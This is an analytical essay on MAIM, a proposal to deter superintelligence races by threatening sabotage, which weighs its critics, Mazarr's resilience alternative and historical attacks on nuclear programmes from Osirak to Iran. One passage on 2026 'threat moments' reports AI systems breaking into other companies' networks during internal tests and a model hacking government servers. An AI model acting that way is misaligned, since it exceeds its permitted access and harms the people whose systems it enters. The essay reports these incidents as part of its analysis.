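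Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that a state under MAIM does not need forces that could survive defeat, because it attacks before its rival finishes the project. They add that it does not have to prove who is responsible for an attack, since a developer who expects sabotage may be deterred even if nobody can trace it. This is a good reply, but it makes MAIM a theory of preventive attack, so the fact that retaliation kept the nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would work.

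### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state has to know about a bid for dominance to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why a state might not know. Chips and data centres are imperfect guides to progress, a breakthrough may come too fast, many laboratories are working at once, and the spying needed to watch them can provoke a crisis. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because better algorithms had made up for a shortage of hardware.

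False alarms could be just as dangerous. If a country bought a large number of chips for a national cloud service, a rival might think it was racing to superintelligence. Suppose a real bid for dominance occurs in one year out of 20, and intelligence services detect nine bids out of ten but also raise a false alarm in one out of every ten years without a bid. Over 200 years there would be 9 true alarms and 19 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be wrong. If inspections reduced false alarms to one in every hundred years without a bid, only about one alarm in six would be false.

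Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they attribute the danger to the race itself, with or without MAIM. They propose more transparency, including inspections, which states could demand by threatening sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this is circular. The threat is supposed to take effect when a rival crosses a red line, but the other state needs the inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it.

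A government could threaten its rival with something other than sabotage to make it admit inspectors. MIRI notes that states usually resist such blackmail. A less provocative approach, based more on agreement than on fear, would be for both states to accept limited checks early, while neither suspects the other of being close to superintelligence.

### Where to draw the line

Even with good information, a government may not know when to act. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI progress is a series of small steps, and a developer can take each one without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. MIRI adds that training a model to program better is also likely to make it better at AI research, whether or not the company intends this, and that developers can make a model much more capable after training it.

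Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. They forecast that superintelligence would take months or years from there, which would give rivals time to respond. MIRI replies that this is the latest point at which anyone could react. It might leave very little time between an ordinary software project and a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

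They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft, which fly more cautiously near NATO countries than they would if nobody ever shot at them. In both cases, though, everyone can see the act once it has happened, whereas two governments could look at the same AI laboratory and honestly disagree about whether people were still directing the research.

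MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier training. Both are easier to monitor. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and threatening to bomb a factory before anyone has built anything dangerous would be harder to justify.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

AI developers can recover from some sabotage. If a training run goes wrong, they can return to the last good copy of the model, and if a data centre is destroyed, they can rebuild it or move the work to another one. David Abecassis's MIRI essay mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis has also watched players in AI crisis exercises sabotage each other repeatedly. The attacks slowed AI development,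 but he had not yet seen a game in which they stopped it.

If sabotage only delays AI development, a state that expects to win the world with AI may try anyway. In a related objection, RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so the threat adds little. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 to a state and a failed attempt wastes effort worth 10.

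| What the rival threatens or offers | Value of holding back | Cost if stopped | Chance of being stopped that would deter the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage alone | 0 | 10 | above 91% |
| Sabotage and wider retaliation | 0 | 100 | above 50% |
| Sabotage, and an agreement to share the gains | 40 | 10 | above 55% |
| All of these | 40 | 100 | above 30% |

A threat of sabotage alone deters only if the sabotage is almost certain to work. Adding a threat of wider retaliation lowers the required chance of success, but wider retaliation is the stage of escalation most likely to lead to war. Offering an acceptable agreement lowers that chance nearly as much without adding to the violence.

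Hendrycks and Khoja do not think sabotage has to succeed completely. A state that insists on racing would have to spend money and time on protection, and might choose less dangerous methods if its rivals aimed their threats at the most dangerous ones. If it ignored every warning and hardened its sites, its rivals would at least know that it intended to keep racing. They also doubt that a state could harden its sites quickly, because the best AI hardware depends on fragile supply chains and many laboratories have lax security.

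Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that relatively few large data centres still held the vast majority of computing power in the summer of 2026. He adds that an attack could come too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it afterwards, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A saboteur who missed the training run would have to find every copy.

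One of MAIM's defenders, in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power centralised even after they no longer needed to, deliberately leaving themselves open to attack. IAPS similarly lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. Thieves could exploit the same weaknesses. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers make their projects resistant to hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles remains, which they consider dangerously unstable.

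### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A Chinese missile strike on American data centres could start a nuclear war. A cyberattack might too, since the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might rather risk domination than nuclear war. If Washington believed this, it could ignore China's threat of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates RAND's stronger objection that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

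Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could begin with measures short of missile strikes. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, and small attacks would show that a state was willing to make larger ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that ideas about acceptable force can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a state that sabotages a rival's bid for total power is defending itself against an aggressor.

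Their reply makes the lower rungs of the ladder believable, but those would probably only delay a project. It does much less to make the upper rungs believable. An American president would also be unlikely to see an American company's new model as an act of war. IAPS observes that the threat might be more convincing in the middle of a war over Taiwan, because attacks on data centres would then seem less extraordinary. Iran, for example, was already at war when it struck data centres in the Gulf.

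The United States also has no settled strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of American AI, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes as a significant gap. The paper proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan of responses and a shorter, vaguer public statement. Until something like that exists, a foreign government considering a small attack has to guess how strongly the United States would respond.

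### Constant suspicion

Rehman and colleagues thought the scheme could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's AI work almost to the point of paranoia. The AI Frontiers article describes how this could lead to an attack. One state expects its rival to strike if the rival believes that state is close to superintelligence, so it considers striking first. The rival can reason the same way, which makes it more dangerous.

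A false report can bring a military close to using force. According to a CNN report described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at the US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. It wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. The case did not involve a rival's AI programme, but it is far harder to check whether a laboratory has automated its research than to check a ship's cargo.

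According to Hendrycks and Khoja, critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least make their behaviour more predictable. Hendrycks and Khoja are partly right, since Operation RYAN fed Moscow's fears without any doctrine of sabotage. Still, a doctrine would give both militaries standing orders to prepare for attacks, and each would know about the other's orders. In the preemptive strike game, attacks were common when both players had a button and rare when only one did. MAIM leaves both sides able to attack and relies on them to discuss when they would do so.

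### Mazarr's alternative

In February 2026 Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, proposed trying to make the buttons less useful. He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

- **Pledges not to attack.** The United States and China would formally promise not to strike each other's AI programmes, and would work together on dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
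- **Better intelligence.** Washington would learn as much as possible about foreign AI work, and would get better at detecting accidents and tracing attacks.
- **Staying level.** It would keep investing in AI, so that it never fell far enough behind to become desperate.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks, pandemics and other emergencies.

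Mazarr emphasizes resilience most. He argues that the nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM reverses this by making a first strike part of the plan. In the strike game, fewer players attacked in the version where an attack did less damage, which gives his view some support.

Two of his colleagues have proposed something similar. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to ride out the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. They would make its AI sector more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a more selfish reason for resilience. A country's long-run benefit from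 AI is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles these well may overtake a rival with better models.

Some of Mazarr's proposals work against each other. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programme while hiding some of its own. If China did the same, both would know less about each other. Each might also see the other's hidden, hardened sites as preparation for a bid for dominance, which is how Hendrycks and Khoja say a state should interpret them. The pledges Mazarr proposes would do little to correct this, and he concedes that the two countries do not trust each other enough for promises to solve the problem.

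Resilience could cause less alarm if a government protected its sites without hiding them. Spare power supplies and duplicate data centres make an attack less useful even when a rival knows about them, and better defences for hospitals and water systems do not threaten anyone.

### Whether AI power is arriving gradually

Mazarr sees no need for threats because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps. He also expects it to reach some fields long before others, and its discoveries to take a long time to become working weapons or products. If he is right, neither side will face a single moment at which it must attack or submit. In Powell's theory of preventive war, slow shifts in power are also less dangerous than fast ones.

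Some events in 2026 fit this account. CNAS described progress in August as steady. Claude Mythos did not give the United States general military superiority, and the best open-weight models stayed close to the frontier. Mazarr also predicted that a series of AI-related "threat moments" might begin within months. Biddle reports that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their systems had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. According to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), news that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. These incidents were serious, but none threatened to put one country in charge of the rest.

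A gradual change can still be very fast, however. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A state whose algorithms are six months behind would need 1.7 times as much computing power as its rival to get the same result at the low end of that range, and nearly eight times as much at the high end. The same six-month lag might therefore frighten a government far more at the high end. MAIM's defenders expect recursion to widen the gap in the same way.

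Mazarr thought that neither government saw a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Since he wrote, Mythos has alarmed the Chinese government. This alarm falls well short of expecting defeat, but one model in one field was enough to cause it, so uneven progress may be less calming than Mazarr hopes.

The record of 2026 supports him on unevenness and, to some extent, on his view that neither country will suddenly leave the other behind. It offers much less assurance about what will happen once AI systems can do AI research without people. A government could reasonably adopt his resilience measures now without relying on his forecast for its security.

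### Whether threats lead to negotiations

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to make states negotiate. Few governments would submit to inspection without a strong reason, and the prospect of losing their data centres could be one. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), two states may both welcome monitoring if neither expects a small lead to last, but a leader that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to accept it, because giving its rival warning would weaken its advantage. The threat of sabotage might give that leader a reason.

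Threats could also help keep an agreement in force. Barnett lists a lack of deterrence and enforcement among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, though he thinks they could reverse it. Threats also depend on agreements. IAPS expects that without good verification, each side in a MAIM standoff would be under pressure to break out first.

But the same fear gives a state a reason to hide. Suppose a government that is not seeking dominance keeps its data centres closed and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a suspicious rival will sabotage them. If inspectors would learn enough to let the rival do three times as much damage, opening the sites makes the government safer only if it cuts the chance of an attack to below about 7 per cent. If what they learned would increase the damage by only a tenth, cutting the chance to 18 per cent would be enough.

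When an inspection would reveal a lot, even innocent governments will refuse it, and a rival already considering sabotage will see the refusal as a sign of guilt. So the kind of openness that states ask for under threat matters. Counting the chips at a site that satellites can already see reveals far less than a full inspection.

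## What happened when states feared a rival's nuclear programme

Since 1941, several governments have faced a similar choice over a rival's nuclear programme that could transform the balance of power. They had to decide whether to bomb it, negotiate over it or live with it. These cases are the closest real test of whether openness and agreements restrain a frightened state, but there are only a few.

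### The record of attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A state was more likely to do either if it had fought the other state before, if the other state was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. The result for past fighting is statistically strong, with an estimated effect nearly three times its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Another team reran the analysis on the original data and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that past fighting is the cause.

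Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, goes through the cases one by one. The main ones are:

| Setting | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Attacks during a war** | The Allies on heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44; Iran on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980; Iraq on Iran's Bushehr power plant, from 1984; the United States on Iraq, 1991 |
| **Attacks on Iraq after its defeat** | The United States, 1993; the United States and Britain, 1998 |
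| **Attacks out of the blue** | Israel on Osirak, 1981; Israel on Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 |
| **Attacks considered but not carried out** | The United States on China, early 1960s; the Soviet Union on China, 1969, and on South Africa, 1970s; India on Pakistan, 1982–87; the United States on North Korea, 1994 |

Most attacks on nuclear programmes took place during wars that were already under way, as Iran's 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres did. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though Britain, France, India and Australia all built or considered building a bomb.

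Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Fuhrmann's own case histories fit this finding badly. He writes that the United States decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. India dropped its plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb al-Kibar because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed it alone. One possible explanation is that the data include attacks that governments only considered. Fear of a rival may lead a government to consider an attack, even if the expected consequences then influence whether it goes ahead.

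States have also tended to attack early. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, points out that states had aimed such strikes at enemies they suspected of developing a nuclear option, not at enemies on the threshold of a bomb. Doreen Horschig's replication data for *Turning a Blind Eye* show an overall rise in preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023.

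If the same predictors applied to AI, an American attack on China's programme would be more likely than a Chinese attack on America's, since the United States is a democracy. But nearly all of this evidence concerns targets that had no nuclear weapons, and China has hundreds.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the Soviet Union feared the American nuclear programme. The United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs the year before and was the only country that had them. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and spies inside the American project had told him a good deal about how to do it.

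In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. No country could have such a plant of its own, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's plant was peaceful. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be alerted and would still have plants on theirs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on transparency and Soviet–American cooperation than on immediate punishment.

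The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted everyone to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and then discuss controls.

The American and Soviet plans each required one side to act first, which left that side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would stop its programme and admit inspectors in return for a promise that the United States would disarm later. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay on lessons for AI, calls this "a pinky promise". Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union had stopped. Better inspectors would not have solved this commitment problem. The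 talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

It is hard to say how much the Baruch Plan's failure proves, because both governments may have made offers they didn't mean. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and concluded that radical schemes for controlling a very dangerous technology can win broad support, though that support can be "tenuous and cynical". A politician who expects the other side to refuse risks little by making a generous offer. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that international control was impossible, but better evidence that a leading state will have trouble persuading a rival to stop and open up first. Washington would be asking roughly that of Beijing if it wanted to inspect Chinese data centres while keeping its own lead.

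### China's bomb

In the early 1960s China offered the United States neither openness nor negotiations over its nuclear programme, and the United States still did not attack. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified papers to reconstruct what US officials knew and considered doing.

American analysts knew very little about China's nuclear programme. China gave its plants code names and built them deep in the interior, where American spy planes had trouble reaching them. An intelligence estimate in December 1960 called the evidence "fragmentary". Analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium and looked mainly for signs of that, but a plant at Lanzhou was producing highly enriched uranium by January 1964. The State Department thought at the time that the plant might never be finished.

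One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". His officials studied air strikes and a raid by Taiwanese commandos. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He expected a nuclear-armed China to become more restrained, because whoever lacked such weapons "shouted the loudest". The Soviet ambassador turned down a similar approach in September 1964.

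Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, weakened the case for an attack without any new information from China. In 1963 he wrote a study of more than 200 pages on what a Chinese bomb would change, and concluded that it would not alter the real balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. In the worked example of preventive war, this amounts to lowering the estimate of how far power would shift.

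In his second study, in April 1964, he examined the attack. He warned that the United States might not know where all the targets were. Destroying the known ones would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably then rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would blame Washington.

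McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, was still drawn to using force, and an official at the arms control agency later complained that Robert Johnson had underrated the danger. But on 15 September 1964 the president's top advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. The president, who was weeks away from an election and did not want a war with China, approved. On 15 October, CIA scientists predicted a test some time in the next six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day, and the scientists then learned from the radioactive debris that they had also been wrong about the plutonium.

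China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the aggression Kennedy had feared did not follow. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. Their account is encouraging about how frightened governments behave, since careful analysis reached decision-makers before anyone acted. But the analysis took several years to reach them, and Kennedy probably never saw the first study.

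Robert Johnson also thought other countries would be more likely to accept an attack on China if China had openly flouted a worldwide arms control agreement. This should worry supporters of AI treaties, because a treaty meant to restrain a frightened state can also give that state a justification for using force.

### Osirak

Israel, by contrast, attacked a reactor that inspectors were already visiting. France had agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq the Osirak research reactor, and Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened the site to IAEA inspectors. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor started up, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

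*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) argues that Iraq could hardly have used the Osiraq reactor to build a bomb unnoticed. IAEA inspectors would have visited once or twice a month, and French technicians were there all the time. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France could refuse to supply.

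Even without inspections, experts disagreed widely about what the reactor could do. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, so their estimates imply very different amounts of warning:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The state with the most to fear from Iraq's reactor had the highest estimate of how much plutonium it could produce. That estimate was not absurd, because the CIA thought Iraq could make 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the reactor's core with uranium, although the agency strongly believed that inspectors or the French would notice.

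Israel had other reasons to doubt the safeguards. In 1975 Saddam Hussein had publicly called the purchase a step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, though French technicians stayed and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq had also agreed to French monitoring only until 1989, so even if inspectors could report in 1981 that no fuel was missing, nobody could guarantee what Iraq would allow ten years later.

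Some of the precautions may also have been secret, and precautions cannot reassure a state that does not know about them or does not believe in them. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes declassified American documents suggesting that the Europeans building Osirak had already quietly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions.

The attack on Osirak had mixed results. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and did the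 new work in places they were not checking.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter doubts that it would have had one even without the raid, because its scientists had still not solved several problems of weapon design. The evidence about Saddam's intentions is less clear. Reiter cites testimony that in 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but the main witness, the former Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza, has changed his story on other points. Iraq might eventually have started a secret programme without the raid, but the raid clearly ended the arrangement that let foreigners watch the centre of Iraq's nuclear effort.

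Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center brief that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little more than a reactor may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while a state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. In 2011, she cited Iran as a country that an attack might push into building a bomb.

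### Agreements that held

The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but some of their agreements, including one between their navies, survived years of very bad relations. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and stop simulating attacks or shining searchlights into the bridges of the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss complaints.

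The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit weapons. It needed no inspectors because an American captain could see for himself whether a Soviet ship was aiming at him, and each navy could return any harassment the next day. Serious incidents became rarer, and the two navies kept meeting annually even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. But the agreement did not stop deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage in the Black Sea.

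The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, more than two-thirds of which were Soviet. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to declared sites for 13 years. Some American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

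This was far more openness than Moscow had accepted before, but its limits made it bearable. The inspectors at Votkinsk did not need to tour the factory, because the treaty banned the whole class of missile and finding a single one would prove a violation. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so complying made neither easier to conquer. Inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of having deployed a banned missile.

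These agreements restrained rivals who were already deterring each other. North Korea in 1994 is a better test of whether an agreement can stop an attack that a state is seriously considering. IAEA inspectors had found irregularities, and North Korea had announced that it would leave the NPT. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Instead, the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

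The 1994 agreement with North Korea comes close to refuting the strong doubt, which is that cooperation cannot help. Washington was frightened and had military plans, and the agreement gave it a better option than attacking. The case does not refute the weak doubt, which is that cooperation cannot restrain states by itself. North Korea could have caused terrible damage in South Korea, so the agreement was not the only thing restraining the United States. The deal also collapsed after 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

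### Iran

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's usual measure, that would have been enough for about ten bombs if Iran had enriched it further. But after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gradually withdrew the extra access it had granted inspectors, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

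Iran and the United States were also negotiating, and Rafael Grossi said in his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* on 9 June that he had been consulting both for months to support the talks. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the bombing began on the day of the planned visit. Israel started the campaign and the United States joined it.

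Inspections had removed much of the uncertainty about Iran's uranium, and what they revealed was alarming. This supports the sceptics' premise that openness can reveal exactly what frightens a rival. It does not show that a more closed Iran would have been safer, since Israel would have had to guess the size of the stockpile. Iran's air defences and regional allies were also unusually weak that year, so Israel could attack at less risk than usual.

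The attacks then ended much of this openness. In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) described the suspension of inspections as complete. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had just agreed in Cairo on how to resume them, and in November the IAEA reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. But war broke out again on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports new strikes on nuclear facilities during it. That September Iran rejected a return to routine inspections. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iranian state media, quotes Iran as calling it "irrational" to expect them under continuous attack.

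By November 2026 inspectors had not seen any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Reuters reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, and the highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle prevents access. Iran has an obvious reason not to cooperate, since telling inspectors where the uranium is might also reveal its location to Israel, which could then bomb it.

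The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the outside world knew were operating. It is now very hard to find out whether it also pushed Iran towards a bomb, as Braut-Hegghammer feared. If Iranian leaders have decided not to build one, they have lost the best way to prove it.

### What the cases have in common

| Frightened state | What it could see | Cooperation on offer | What it did |
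|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | A good deal, through spies | International control, with American disarmament last | Continued its crash programme |
| United States, 1960–64 | Very little | None from China | Considered an attack, then accepted the bomb |
| Israel, 1981 | A reactor under inspection | Safeguards and French monitoring | Attacked |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1972 and 1987 | Each other's ships; declared missile sites | Specific rules that bound both sides | Mostly kept to them |
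| United States, 1994 | A partly inspected programme | A freeze in return for energy | Made the deal |
| Israel and United States, 2025 | The uranium stock in detail, other parts poorly | Inspections and talks | Attacked |

How much a state could see of a rival's nuclear programme is a poor predictor of whether it attacked. China's programme was the most secretive of these and escaped attack, while Iraq and Iran were attacked despite having inspectors. The expected effort of an attack and its chance of success are better predictors. Israel could hope to destroy Osirak in two minutes, whereas the American plan for China needed many sorties and might have missed some of the targets.

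This comparison is biased against inspection, because every case began with a frightened state. Japan has a large civilian nuclear industry under safeguards, and no state plans to bomb it. Alliances and democracy explain much of that, but inspection may also help, and there are few records of fears it prevented. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes in the 1980s. Their presidents visited each other's sensitive plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes. They were never close to war, so their example is weak evidence that openness can restrain a government already considering an attack. It suggests that openness works best before fear has grown that far.

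Inspections reassured a rival most when their breakdown would not have been disastrous. In both Iraq and Iran, inspectors could report on the current state of the nuclear programme but could not guarantee that their access would continue. The INF Treaty had the same weakness, since either side could withdraw with six months' notice. The weakness mattered less there because a state that withdrew could not gain a decisive advantage before the other responded.

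### How AI differs

Some differences between nuclear programmes and AI development make restraint harder, and others make an attack less attractive. China's and Iraq's nuclear programmes belonged to their governments, so a promise from either government would have covered its programme. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government would have to control those companies before it could make a convincing promise. Foreign suppliers also have less control over AI development. France could have stopped work at Osirak by refusing to send more fuel, but a country that stops selling AI chips cannot switch off the ones it has already sold.

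Another difference is that software can be copied. Inspectors can weigh uranium, yet they have lost track of Iran's. Copies of an AI model would be even harder to track, because they have no weight and copying leaves the original in place. Since copies can survive an attack, a worried state may want to strike before its rival finishes training the system. Attackers have tended to strike nuclear programmes early even without this reason.

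Osirak and Bushehr were attacked even though they were civilian facilities. But few people would have noticed if Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, had stopped running. The chips that train AI models can also run services for banks, hospitals and ordinary users, many of them in other countries and some perhaps in the attacker's own. This mixed use gives states more reason not to attack, but it also makes inspection more intrusive than watching the gate of a missile factory.

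Governments have no shared experience of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In its discussion of the Baruch Plan, BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments have to control them. The lack of such a disaster makes it harder to win support for ambitious agreements, though it may also mean that fewer leaders are frightened enough to attack.

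The most important difference may be that an AI programme might never have a moment as clear as a first nuclear test. American instruments detected China's test at once, and within days scientists knew what kind of bomb it was. The test also weakened the case for prevention, because China had already built the bomb that Washington had wanted to stop. President Johnson could reassure his allies and adjust to a danger that his advisers understood fairly well. With AI, a rival could fear that each new model was the last one it had time to stop, and if that model turned out to be harmless, it could fear the same about the next.

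Robert Johnson's argument for accepting the Chinese bomb might not apply to AI either. He could show that the United States would remain far stronger than a China with a few crude weapons. An official making the same case about a rival's AI would have to show that the rival's lead would not keep growing.

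## What states have agreed on AI, and what made agreement possible

Governments have been negotiating about AI since 2023. By December 2026 they had produced a treaty, several declarations, two UN bodies and several understandings between the United States and China, the two states with the most reason to fear each other's AI. No government has yet had to decide whether to tolerate a rival's powerful AI, as the United States decided in 1964 to tolerate China's nuclear weapons.

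### Agreements among many states

The treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the most binding agreement on AI, but it leaves out the uses that make states afraid of each other. It excludes national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

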